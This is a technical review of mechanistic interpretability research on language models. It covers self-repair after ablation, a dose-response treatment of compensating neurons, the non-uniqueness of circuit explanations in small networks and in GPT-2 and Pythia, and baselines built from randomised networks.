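They also describe two toy models in which removing a component has no effect. The output is y = x + f, where x normally has the value u and f is the contribution of a later component:

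- Erasure: f = −x.
- Self-repair: f = 0 while x = u, and f = u if x has any other value.

Setting x to 0 leaves y unchanged under both erasure and self-repair. Under erasure, y is 0 before and after because the later component was already cancelling x. Under self-repair, y stays at u because the later component, which had contributed nothing, makes up for the loss of x. McGrath and colleagues found that the behaviour of the MLP layers resembled erasure, while that of the attention layers resembled self-repair.

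### Copy suppression, normalisation and opposing neurons

Also in 2023, McDougall and co-authors described a mechanism they called copy suppression in GPT-2 small. According to the summary by Ahmad and colleagues, one head lowers the score of whatever word the model is currently predicting. The head is head 7 in layer 10, one of the two negative name movers in the name-completion circuit. Removing the name movers makes the model predict "Mary" less strongly, so this head suppresses "Mary" less, and the score partly recovers even though no other head has taken over the task.

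Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, regard copy suppression as only part of the explanation for backup behaviour. They looked for self-repair on general text instead of a single task. In their main experiment they ablated one attention head at a time in Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters, on a million tokens (words or pieces of words) from its training data. They defined self-repair as

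self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, in models of several families and sizes, but the repair was incomplete. It also varied greatly from token to token, from far less than the head's contribution to more than that contribution, in which case the model did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was noisy and unlikely to have a single clear mechanism.

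One mechanism they identified is normalisation. Before a model computes its final scores, it divides the residual stream by a number S proportional to the stream's overall size. Components that favour the same word tend to push the stream in similar directions, so removing one of them usually makes the stream smaller. The model then divides by a smaller number, S′, which enlarges everything that remains. If ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect, the logit changes by

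(S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE.

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and the scale ratio S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, instead of −0.5. The 2% change in scale makes up for more than half of the loss, without any other component changing its output.

Rushing and Nanda examined one attention head in Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. They measured the ratio S/S′, which exceeds 1 when normalisation amplifies the remaining components after the head's output is replaced. It exceeded 1 on 91% of these tokens when they used a value from other text as the replacement, 99% when they used the head's average output, and 100% when they used zero. They estimate that normalisation may account for 30% of self-repair. This part of self-repair gives more weight to components that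 already supported the answer, without adding a new cause.

The other mechanism is the erasure that McGrath and colleagues had seen in the MLP layers. Rushing and Nanda traced it to a few neurons on each prompt, though which neurons are involved varies between prompts. These neurons counteract an earlier head, and they do so less when that head is removed.

### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair looks noisy because ablations change a component by an uncontrolled amount. They treat the size of the change as a dose, vary it, and measure how later components respond.

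In their experiments, a model must answer whether a statement is true or false. Each true statement has a false partner that differs only in the fact it asserts. They tested versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral with 7 to 9 billion parameters, all instruction-tuned (trained further to follow instructions). For each model, they kept only the pairs it answered correctly, which left between 478 and 598 pairs. They measured the difference between the average logit for the correct answer and the average logit for the wrong one.

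In each model, Ahmad and colleagues identified a core of one or two neurons that strongly support the correct answer. Let a be a core neuron's activation on a statement and a′ its activation on the partner. The midpoint is m = (a + a′)/2 and the contrast is Δ = a′ − a. At a dose of λ, the researcher sets the neuron's activation to

a(λ) = m − (λ/2)Δ.

A dose of +1 leaves the activation as it was, and a dose of −1 gives it the partner's value. At 0, the activation is halfway between the two and no longer distinguishes true from false. Rearranging the formula gives the dose that corresponds to any replacement value v:

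λ(v) = 2(m − v)/Δ.

Suppose a core neuron's activation is 4 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. Setting it to 0 gives a dose of 2(3 − 0)/(2 − 4) = −3 on the true statement and +3 on the false one. Zero ablation, which most people would call removal, therefore triples the neuron's signal on both statements and also reverses it on the true one.

In this example, setting the neuron to its average over a balanced set of statements gives a dose close to 0. In the real data, doing this gave a dose as large as 5.1 for some pairs, because the formula divides by a contrast that may be small. Resampling the neuron's value from another statement gives a dose near +1 or −1, depending on whether that statement is of the same kind.

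Uneven doses could explain some of the variation that Rushing and Nanda observed. But their experiments used general text, where a token has no obvious opposite, so the true/false task cannot be used to measure how much uneven doses explain.

To measure a later component's contribution at a given dose, Ahmad and colleagues use one intervention inside another:

1. Run the model on a statement with the core at the chosen dose, and record the margin.
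2. Run it on the partner statement with the core at the same dose, and store the later component's activation.
3. Repeat the run from step 1, but give the later component the stored activation. The resulting drop in the margin is its contribution, E.

A positive E means that the component supports the correct answer, and a negative E means that it works against it. For doses between +1 and −1, Ahmad and colleagues propose the law

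E(λ) = own + γλ.

The term "own" is the component's contribution at the neutral dose, and γ is its gain, or how much that contribution changes per unit of dose. A component is a relay if γ is positive, because it passes on the core's signal, and a counterweight if γ is negative, because it acts against that signal. On this account, the apparent repair is a weakening of opposition that existed before the ablation.

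### One counterweight at several doses

Neuron 13,033 in layer 27 of Qwen lowers the score of "false" and several of its variants. For true statements, the fitted line is E(λ) = −1.78 − 1.16λ.

| Dose | Core's signal | Measured E, true statements | Measured E, false statements | Fitted line, true statements |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| +1 | Intact | −2.86 | −2.88 | −2.94 |
| −1 | Reversed | −0.50 | −0.51 | −0.62 |
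| −3 | Reversed and tripled | +2.93 | +3.22 | +1.71 |
| −5 | Reversed, five times as strong | +3.95 | +4.45 | +4.03 |
| −7 | Reversed, seven times as strong | +4.08 | +4.65 | +6.36 |

On the intact run, the neuron reduces the margin for the correct answer by almost 3. At the neutral dose, the reduction read from the line is 1.78. The other 1.16 disappears along with the core's signal and would look like repair. With the signal fully reversed, the neuron still reduces the margin slightly. It increases the margin only at doses beyond −1, which are outside the core's range of activations on ordinary statements.

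Beyond −1, the measured contribution first rises faster than the line and then levels off. Ahmad and colleagues therefore don't apply the law there.

The contribution of neuron 7,088 in layer 38 of Gemma changes sign sooner. On true statements, it goes from −1.42 on the intact run to +0.47 at a dose of −1. In a sample of 50 pairs, the neuron restored 17% of the margin lost on true statements and 25% of the margin lost on false ones. Its fitted lines are still negative at the neutral dose, so it supports the correct answer only after the core has begun to favour the wrong one.

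### How well the law holds

Reversing the core's signal so that it counted against the correct answer removed between 52.7% and 56.6% of the total margin, depending on the model. Setting the signal to neutral would probably remove less.

The law concerns 81 directions in later parts of the four models. A direction here is a single neuron or a comparable fixed unit inside an attention head or MLP layer. The gain was reliably different from zero in 68 of them, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Of the other 13, seven had gains close to zero and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold.

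Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then took new measurements at +1/2 and −1/2. R², the share of the variation in the new measurements that the lines predicted, ranged from 0.65 in Mistral to 0.91 in Llama, and the typical error was 9% of a direction's range.

This is good evidence that the response is smooth, but weaker evidence that it is a straight line. Joining the measured points on either side of each new dose reduced the weighted squared error by a factor of about four, and fitting a curve through the three original points reduced it by a factor of about six. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that the test does not favour a line over other smooth curves. A component that switches on gradually could also produce a smooth response.

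Directions tended to have larger gains when their input weights, the fixed numbers that multiply incoming signals, matched the core's output more closely. The rank correlations were between 0.55 and 0.82. The gains therefore reflect how training connected the components. This does not settle whether the later components were active beforehand, since a dormant backup would also respond through fixed weights.

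Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the change in the three neurons checked. This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda's estimate of 30%, because deleting a component usually makes the residual stream smaller, while reversing its signal doesn't necessarily do so.

In GPT-2 small, Ahmad and colleagues changed the dose of two of the three name movers and measured ten later heads in the name-completion circuit. Seven followed the law, all with negative gains. The copy-suppression head's gain was the largest in magnitude at −0.89, seven times the size of the next. Five of the others were documented backup heads.

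Two of the remaining three heads barely responded. The third, the other negative name mover, had a curved response. This response became nearly straight when Ahmad and colleagues changed the copy-suppression head together with the name movers, which suggests that much of the core's influence on the third head had passed through the copy-suppression head.

The count of seven depends partly on the measurement from the intact run. Without that measurement, two of the seven heads fail the test, and one head that the intervention cannot affect passes.

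The choice of directions also limits the result. Ahmad and colleagues searched the weights of the four larger models for directions that raise or lower words related to truth and falsity. They fixed the list before varying any doses, so they didn't choose directions based on how those directions responded. But in Qwen alone, 6,310 directions met the description, and the tests covered only 22 of them. The core could not affect six of those. The list would also miss components that compensate but have no obvious connection to such words. Ahmad and colleagues say that the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays is specific to their selection, and that other tasks, especially those requiring longer answers, remain untested.

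### What a compensating component was doing before

McGrath and colleagues asked whether responsibility for an output lies with the layer that acts in the intact network or with the parts that compensate when it is gone. The answer depends on what those parts contributed to the intact run. Suppose component A adds 2 to an answer's score, and removing it lowers the score from 3 to 2.5. Self-repair is 1.5, and component B is responsible for all of it. Two different histories fit these numbers:

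| Case | A | B | Everything else | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| B is dormant, intact run | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| B is dormant, A removed | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| B opposes the answer, intact run | 2 | −1.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| B opposes the answer, A removed | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

If B was dormant, it is a silent backup, and an explanation that lists every component except B is complete for the intact run. If B was opposing the answer, the same explanation leaves out a cause that was already lowering the score by 1.5, so the listed contributions add up to 4.5 although the actual score is 3.

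A straight-line response doesn't tell us which history is correct. In the small preemption network described earlier, the backup's activation is h2 = x2(1 − h1). Let x2 be 1, and let a dose of +1 correspond to h1 = 1 and a dose of −1 to h1 = 0. Then

h2 = 1/2 − λ/2.

This backup follows the law exactly, with an own contribution of 1/2 and a gain of −1/2. It meets the definition of a counterweight, but it is also dormant, because its contribution at a dose of +1 is 0.

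What matters for the intact run is the value of own + γ, which is the contribution at a dose of +1. A negative value means that the component opposes the answer, zero means that it is dormant, and a positive value means that it helps. All three are compatible with a negative gain, and the data contain examples close to each:

- The Qwen neuron, at about −2.9, clearly opposes the correct answer.
- One direction in a Llama attention head has an own contribution of about +0.001 and a gain of about −0.001. Ahmad and colleagues class it as inactive on the intact run, though its effect is tiny at every dose up to a full reversal.
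- One direction in a Mistral attention head has an own contribution of +0.302 and a gain of −0.083, so it adds about 0.22 to the correct answer's margin.

The same caution applies to GPT-2, where a negative gain does not show that a head lowers the correct name's score. One of the seven heads with negative gains is the third name mover, which raises that score but helps less while the other two name movers are active. The backup heads also jointly raised the score on the intact run. The negative gains are evidence against the idea that the seven heads are idle until an ablation activates them, but some of these heads may be additional causes of the answer.

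The most direct way to tell whether B was dormant or opposing the answer is to remove B from the intact model and leave A in place. In the example, the score stays at 3 if B was dormant, rises to 4.5 if B was opposing it, and falls if B was helping. Other components may compensate for the loss of B, so a researcher would also have to measure B's direct effect.

Holding B at its intact value while removing A does not distinguish the two cases, because the score falls to 1 in both (0 + 0 + 1 and 0 − 1.5 + 2.5). Gong and colleagues used this kind of test on the heads they selected in GPT-2. The test measures how much of the compensation depends on those heads, but not what they did before the removal.

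Small reductions in A's signal can show whether B has a threshold. A component that switches on would stay at its resting value until the signal fell below some level, while a counterweight would respond from the start. Ahmad and colleagues took only one measurement between the intact run and the neutral dose, too few to find a threshold near the intact value. They accept that their results don't rule out what they call genuine gating, in which a component has almost no coupling to the core in the intact model and becomes active only under ablation.

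The law also describes averages over hundreds of pairs. A neuron may work against the answer on some statements, be inactive on others, and still have a negative average. A researcher therefore has to measure the neuron's contribution on a particular statement to decide whether the explanation of that answer has left the neuron out.

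## Small networks in which every explanation can be listed

A researcher who finds one good explanation of a model with billions of parameters can't tell how many others are equally good, but a computer can check every candidate in a network with a handful of neurons. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, 2025) uses this exhaustive search to test whether mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a network into steps a person can follow, leads to a single explanation.

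Identifiability is an idea from statistics, where a quantity is identifiable if the evidence fits only one value of it. Likewise, an explanation of a network is identifiable if it is the only candidate that passes researchers' tests.

The networks were multi-layer perceptrons, in which each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple function such as ReLU to it. One had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It learned XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. It had 6 + 9 + 3 = 18 connections, so 2¹⁸ = 262,144 subsets of connections could serve as a circuit.

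### Two search strategies

In this setting, an explanation consists of an algorithm, which is a sequence of logic gates such as AND and OR, and a location, which is the set of neurons that carry out each gate. Researchers can start with either the algorithm or the location.

The "where-then-what" strategy is to look for a circuit and then interpret it. Circuit error measures how far the circuit's outputs differ from the full network's. The interpretation assigns a gate to each neuron and a truth value to each of the neuron's activations. It is consistent if, on every input, each neuron's activation is assigned the truth value that its gate should output.

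In "what-then-where", they propose an algorithm and then search the network for neurons that behave like its variables. The test is an interchange intervention, which amounts to patching the network and the algorithm in parallel:

1. Choose a base input, a source input and one variable of the algorithm.
2. Run the algorithm on the base input, but give the variable the value it has on the source input.
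3. Run the network on the base input, but give the matching neurons the activations they have on the source input.
4. Check whether the two outputs agree.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of trials in which they do.

### Competing explanations of one XOR network

A network with hand-picked weights is enough to show how these criteria can accept several explanations. It has three neurons in its first hidden layer and uses two in its second:

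p = ReLU(x1 − x2), q = ReLU(x2 − x1), r = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

u = ReLU(p + q + r), v = ReLU(r)

output = u − v, read as true if it exceeds 1/2.

| x1, x2 | p | q | r | u | v | Output |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a circuit is a subset of these five neurons, with the others set to 0. Of the 32 subsets, three have no circuit error: all five neurons, the four without r, and the three neurons p, q and u. A researcher who prefers small circuits would choose the three-neuron circuit, which computes XOR by detecting each input separately and combining the results. A researcher who starts from the formula "at least one input, but not both" would instead find the formula's two variables in u and v.

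| | Smallest circuit | Algorithm located in u and v |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | (x1 and not x2) or (x2 and not x1) | (x1 or x2) and not (x1 and x2) |
| Neurons named | p, q, u | u, v |
| Meaning of u | Exactly one input is on | At least one input is on |
| Value of u when both inputs are on | 0 | 1 |

The two explanations contradict each other about u. Checking the activations in the intact network resolves this, because u is 1 when both inputs are on. Removing r changed what u detects without changing the circuit's output. The smallest circuit also omits v, even though v is a cause of the output. When both inputs are on, the intact network outputs 0 only because v cancels u, and removing v alone raises the output to 1.

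The smallest circuit alone has 2 × 2³ = 16 consistent interpretations. The gate that combines p and q could be OR or XOR, since p and q are never on together. Each of the three neurons can also be read in reverse, with 0 standing for true, if the gates change to match. Reversing a reading only changes the notation, but OR and XOR give different outputs if someone forces p and q on together.

Interchange interventions can make that change. With four base inputs, four source inputs and two variables, there are 32 trials. In the full network, the OR of p and q predicts the output in all 32, while XOR fails in two. The claim that u means "exactly one input is on" predicts the output in only 11 of its 16 trials.

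The algorithm located in u and v also scores 100%, so IIA does not rule out either of these two different algorithms. Both are correct here, since one describes the first layer and the other describes the second, but it would be wrong to call either one the network's only algorithm. An algorithm can also have more than one location. If a network passes a value unchanged from one neuron to the next, a variable with that value may match either neuron.

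Méloux and colleagues found all four kinds of non-uniqueness in the networks they trained. Several circuits reproduced the behaviour without error, a single circuit had several consistent interpretations, several algorithms passed the interchange test, and one algorithm could pass it in several places in the network. They describe many of the explanations as incompatible.

### Network size, training task and stricter criteria

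The ambiguity persisted when Méloux and colleagues varied the size of the network, the length of training, the amount of noise and the number of tasks learned at once, so it does not appear to be peculiar to very small or undertrained networks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that the number of valid explanations in these small networks grew dramatically with size. It also reports that explanations are not unique in pretrained language models.

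A later study of small networks trained on Boolean tasks, *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, presented at ICLR 2026, looked for the conditions that produce equivalent circuits. Networks with wider hidden layers had significantly more of them. The study also tested training methods that encourage sparsity, including L1 regularisation, which penalises the total size of the weights and so pushes many of them to zero. These methods were only weakly linked to a network having only one circuit.

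Task complexity strongly predicted non-uniqueness. As tasks became simpler, the networks came to rely on a single causal pathway, yet the number of redundant circuits increased. The number of circuits is therefore a poor measure of the number of causes. In the hand-built network, all three error-free circuits contain p, q and u and differ only in whether they include neurons whose effects cancel.

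Many incompatible circuits remain on the list even when each must be both faithful and minimal. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes four meanings of "minimal", using a network whose output is the XOR of five components. If two of the components always have the same value, they cancel, so removing both leaves the output unchanged, even where removing only one would change it. A circuit can therefore be larger than necessary even if no single component can be removed. Under the strictest of the four definitions, a circuit is minimal only if no faithful circuit has fewer components.

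In the toy networks of *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, counterfactual tests ruled out more candidate explanations than observation or intervention alone, but they still did not determine which connections belonged to the circuit.

### Plausible explanations of untrained networks

If so many explanations fit a trained network, some may also fit a network that has learned nothing. Méloux, Dirupo, Portet and Peyrard discuss this problem in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025). The title refers to a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Parts of its brain seemed to respond because the standard analysis ran a large number of statistical tests without correcting for false positives.

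Méloux and his co-authors reproduced the effect with BERT, a language model from 2018, after replacing all its weights with random ones. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and found activations that correlated with whether the review was positive. The usual correction for multiple tests would probably remove those correlations. Earlier studies had found cases that are harder to dismiss. Heat maps over images could still look plausible after researchers randomised the network's weights, and searches for circuits and for causally aligned algorithms also returned explanations of random networks.

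Much of the trouble comes from measuring against the wrong standard. A probe is a simple classifier that someone trains to read a property, such as positive or negative sentiment, from a network's activations. Researchers often compare its accuracy with guessing. Méloux and his co-authors compare it with the accuracy of probes on random versions of the same network. If B random versions yield k probes that do at least as well as the probe on the trained network, then

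p-value = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

With 20 random versions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so a test with only 20 can meet the usual 5% standard.

They ran the test with 100 random versions in three experiments:

- On 1,000 film-review sentences, probes on every layer of trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random versions.
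- When probes had to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers did reliably better than the random versions.
- When probes had to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names in a small Pythia model, the word representations that enter the first layer already explained about 45% of the variation. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the network. The trained model's final layers did reliably better than the random ones.

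Information can be present in a trained network even if a probe does no better there than on a random network, because the lists of numbers that represent the input words already contain information about meaning and grammar, and much of it remains after passing through random layers. The comparison measures how much the trained layers add, but the network may not use what the probe finds. In the hand-built XOR network, for example, r is on exactly when both inputs are on, so a probe could read AND from it perfectly. Yet changing r never affects the output, because its effects through u and v cancel.

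### Explanations as statistical estimates

A comparison with random networks can expose a spurious explanation, but it can't choose between two genuine ones. For that, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating an explanation as an estimate. Researchers would first state three things: which questions about the network the explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure error. The score of a candidate explanation e is

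L(e) = average over the questions of D(network's answer, e's answer),

where D is the error measure. The task is identifiable if exactly one candidate has the lowest score, apart from differences that the researchers have agreed to ignore. Existing tests are special cases. With interchange interventions as the questions, and an error of 1 for each wrong output and 0 for each right one, L is simply 1 − IIA.

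Méloux et al. give the example of a network with two redundant pathways. Components A and B each copy the input X, which is 0 or 1, and the output is A OR B. The four possible circuits contain neither component, only A, only B, or both. Components outside the circuit are set to 0, and attempts to change them don't affect the circuit.

| Question | Network's output | Circuit with A only | Circuit with A and B |
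|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | X | X | X |
| A set to 0 | X | 0 | X |
| A set to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B set to 0 | X | X | X |
| B set to 1 | 1 | X | 1 |

If the only question is the one in the top row, A alone, B alone and the pair all score perfectly. Preferring small circuits then makes the result worse, because it rules out the pair, which is the only exhaustive explanation. It also cannot decide between A and B. Swapping them leaves the network unchanged, so any rule that treats the two alike must give them the same score.

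The interventions remove the ambiguity because only the circuit with both A and B gives the right answer under all of them. The circuit with A alone gives the wrong answer when A is set to 0 and X is 1, and when B is set to 1 and X is 0. The circuit with B alone fails in the same cases with A and B swapped. Setting A to 0 in both the network and the circuit is the completeness test that Wang and colleagues used on GPT-2.

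When at least one candidate answers every question correctly, adding questions can shrink the set of perfect explanations but never enlarge it. Knowing which questions to add is difficult. The two pathways in this example are easy to see, but in a large network a backup may work only in certain contexts, and finding the interventions that distinguish the candidates is an open problem.

Méloux and his co-authors distinguish this overdetermination from underspecification, in which several models predict the limited observations equally well. They recommend richer interventions for overdetermination and a narrower range of permitted explanations for underspecification. The distinction matters because narrowing the range when two pathways are really at work would hide one of them.

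They want researchers to report all the explanations that remain, not an arbitrary one. In the two-pathway example without interventions, researchers should report that either pathway is enough. They also ask for a measure of uncertainty, which researchers could get, for example, by repeating the analysis with different data or random seeds. A researcher could still choose questions or candidates that favour a preferred explanation, but would have to disclose the choice so that readers can recognise it as an assumption.

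### Whether an explanation needs to be unique

Méloux and colleagues leave open how much uniqueness matters. Researchers could tighten the criteria, for example by using stronger causal tests or requiring an explanation to pass several kinds of test. They could also decide that an explanation need not be unique if its purpose is to predict or control the network, though non-uniqueness is a harder problem if the purpose is understanding. A third possibility is that non-uniqueness is a fundamental limit, as in sciences where several valid theories coexist.

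Some non-uniqueness is unavoidable. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that an interpretation depends on the chosen level of abstraction, so the same circuit can have different interpretations at different levels. At one extreme, every circuit is an interpretation of itself, which is completely accurate but useless. These differences are compatible with realism, the view that a network implements one particular algorithm. But a realist needs evidence that can distinguish that algorithm from its competitors, and many common tests don't provide it.

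The pragmatic answer works better for prediction than for control. In the network with two pathways, an explanation that names only A predicts every output correctly as long as nobody alters the network. But disabling only A would not switch the output off, just as removing only the name movers barely affected GPT-2's completions.

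## Many circuits for one task in pretrained language models

GPT-2 small has about 32,500 connections between its components, so a computer can't check every subgraph, but one good alternative circuit is enough to show that an explanation is not unique. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for alternative circuits for the name-completion task (IOI) and for tasks involving English grammar and Python documentation. They argue against the assumption that a model performs each task through one internal mechanism, or nearly one, which they call the Functional Anisotropy Hypothesis.

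Their explanations consist of edges rather than whole heads. An edge is one component's contribution to what a later component reads from the residual stream. Removing an edge hides the earlier component's output from that later component only.

### Circuits that must work alone

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, object that the average activations Wang and colleagues used outside the IOI circuit still carry traces of the original information. When they instead set everything outside circuits from earlier work to zero, the circuits' performance fell to nearly random. They concluded that a circuit should perform its task without help from the rest of the model. Chen and colleagues use the term "sheaf" for a subgraph that contributes to the output in the full model and also performs the task alone, with all other edges set to zero.

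Using zero as the baseline can greatly change a component's input. A component that normally receives the sum of dozens of outputs may receive only one of them in a sheaf, so it may behave differently there than in the intact model.

The method of Yu and colleagues, DiscoGP, finds sheaves by training a mask, which marks each edge as kept or removed. The model's own weights stay fixed. The search repeats three steps:

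1. Give each edge i an adjustable number lᵢ, and keep the edge with probability σ(lᵢ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−lᵢ)).
2. Draw a mask at random from these probabilities and run the model with the removed edges set to zero.
3. Score the result and adjust the numbers to improve it. A yes-or-no choice has no useful gradient, so the search uses the gradient of a smooth approximation.

Chen and colleagues use a score with four parts, which the search tries to make as small as possible:

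L = L_fidelity + λ_s L_sparsity + λ_c L_complete + λ_o L_overlap.

The λs set the weight of each term. The fidelity term falls as the masked model gives more probability to the full model's answer. The sparsity term is the average probability of keeping an edge. The completeness term falls as the complement, which is the model with the selected edges removed, comes closer to giving every possible answer the same probability.

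Chen and colleagues added the overlap term. If R is the set of edges that earlier searches selected and |E| is the total number of edges, then

L_overlap = (1/|E|) Σ σ(lᵢ), summed over the edges i in R.

Reusing an edge now has a cost, so each new search looks for a sheaf that avoids the previous ones.

### Two sheaves, then twenty

On the IOI task, the search found two sheaves with 100% accuracy, meaning that both gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name in every sentence. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

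| | Sheaf A | Sheaf B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Share of all edges | 3.56% | 3.97% |
| Accuracy alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the complement | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The two sheaves share 96 edges, or 4.1% of the 2,351 edges in either one. Chen and colleagues describe this as close to chance, although two random sets of the same sizes would share only about 46. On the other tasks, the overlap was 5% to 11%. When the searches differed only in their random starting points and had no overlap penalty, two IOI sheaves shared 18.5% of their combined edges. A researcher might take that figure as a sign that the method was converging on one answer.

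The sheaves use mostly the same heads and MLPs but connect them differently. Each uses about 70% of the components, and 64% of the components used by either appear in both, compared with about 54% for random sets of the same sizes.

Chen and colleagues then ran the search twenty times. The first two sheaves in this series shared 213 edges, but only 11 edges appeared in all twenty, and together the twenty contained 7,382 different edges. The sheaves averaged 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy. The same pattern appeared in Pythia-160M, where all twenty sheaves shared 39 edges and together contained 11,470, though they averaged only 80% accuracy.

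Chen and colleagues conclude from the shrinking intersection that the searches do not converge on a common core. However, twenty random sets the size of these sheaves would almost certainly have no edge in common, and the intersection in GPT-2 stopped shrinking after the sixteenth sheaf. The 11 remaining edges also achieved more than 90% accuracy on their own. The twenty sheaves share these edges despite a penalty for reuse and differ in hundreds of others, so they are not twenty separate ways of completing the sentence.

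### A sheaf with three edges

Chen and colleagues searched within the 11 edges for the smallest subgraph that still performed the task. They found one with three edges, which was 86.7% accurate alone:

- from the input to the first MLP
- from the first MLP to the value input of head 7 in layer 10
- from that head to the output.

A head's value input determines what information it passes on from each word, while its query and key inputs determine how much attention it gives each word. The three-edge sheaf sets the query and key inputs to zero, so the head attends to all words equally.

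This suggests that the sheaf works through copy suppression. Head 7 in layer 10, the copy-suppression head, lowers the scores of words it attends to. "John" appears twice in the sentence and "Mary" only once, so equal attention to every word should lower the score of "John" more, leaving "Mary" ahead. If so, the sheaf gets the right answer from a component that lowers that answer's score in the intact model.

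The three edges matter to the larger sheaves as well. Removing them from the IOI sheaves lowered average accuracy to 52.3%, and searches that could not use any of them failed to find a sheaf above 80%. But no single edge was indispensable in the full model:

| Edges removed from the full model | Accuracy |
|---|---:|
| None | 100% |
| Any one of the three | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two of the three | 31.3–31.6% |
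| All three | 31.2% |

Removing any two of these edges makes the model prefer the wrong name in more than two thirds of cases, although removing them one at a time would make them seem hardly to matter. Breaking the three-edge chain can't account for all the losses, because removing its last edge already disconnects it. Any further damage from removing a second edge must come through other routes.

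Chen and colleagues also argue that the model doesn't need the three edges as a group. Some sentences in the IOI dataset name Mary first, and others name John first. When they trained sheaves on only one of these orders, they found sparse sheaves that worked without any of the three edges. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the answer is always the first name in one set and the second in the other. A mask trained on a single order could succeed by selecting a position, without detecting which name appears twice.

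### Datasets that mix mechanisms

The choice of examples can also hide a model's use of different mechanisms. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) combined tasks to test whether a circuit search would reveal the mixture. One mixture contained simple additions and entity-binding questions, which list boxes and their contents and then ask, for example, what is in box D.

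For each dataset, they selected 5% of the edges in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using a gradient-based estimate of each edge's importance averaged over the examples. They then measured faithfulness on a scale where 1 matches the full model and 0 matches a model with the whole circuit ablated.

| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---:|---:|
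| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition circuit and the entity-binding circuit hardly work on each other's examples, but the circuit from the mixture works on both. 28% of its edges also appear in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. One cannot tell from its high faithfulness that it combines two mechanisms.

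Rai and colleagues tested whether the same thing happens within a single task by varying the wording, complexity or subject matter of four tasks, including IOI, and finding a circuit for each version. Across three models, they compared 136 pairs of versions. Both circuits worked on the other version in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in seven. The faithfulness of one circuit fell from 0.93 on questions about the first item in a list, for which it was found, to 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

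The seven pairs that failed in both directions are good evidence that a model can handle examples of the same task differently. The 86 pairs that failed in only one direction are harder to interpret, since one version may need everything the other needs and something more. Rai and colleagues propose grouping examples by which edges seem important for each example, then finding a separate circuit for each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses about different mechanisms and test them by checking whether each circuit works outside its own group.

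This diversity differs from overdetermination because a model may use one mechanism for the first item in a list and another for the eighth without ever using both for the same answer. A circuit found on the whole dataset can then leave out some of what happens on one example and include parts that aren't needed for that example.

### Different edges with the same function

Circuits that look different may still do the same thing, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a word from earlier in a sequence. Each sequence contained five random words, a target word and ten distracting words, followed by the first five words again, and the correct continuation was the target word. The task stayed the same, but the words came from four groups that ranged from less to more common in the training data.

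The study found circuits for each group and for a mixed control group, with three repetitions per model, or 75 circuits in all. It used ACDC, which tests edges one by one and removes those with little effect on the output. Circuits for the same group overlapped slightly more than circuits for different groups, and in most models the circuits for less common words were larger. Judging from their structure alone, the circuits appeared to specialise in particular word frequencies.

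The study calls this appearance phantom specialization because it disappeared when the study tested what the edges did:

- Edges found for only one group had 0% accuracy alone. Added to the edges common to all groups, they improved accuracy on the other groups by 81% to 97% as much as on their own.
- Between 87% and 93% of these edges appeared in only one of the three repetitions.
- In the four larger models, edges found for at least three of the five groups recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that separated the strict common core from the full circuits.
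- Replacing an internal activation with one from a different frequency group worked as well as replacing it with one from the same group. In the four larger models, at least 94% of outputs changed to match the source of the new activation.

The strict common core, the edges found for all five groups, recovered just 14% of the circuit's accuracy in the largest model. The edges needed to recover the rest were common to most groups, though not all. A shrinking intersection therefore doesn't prove that the groups share no mechanism, since a search can leave out an edge whenever another edge compensates for it.

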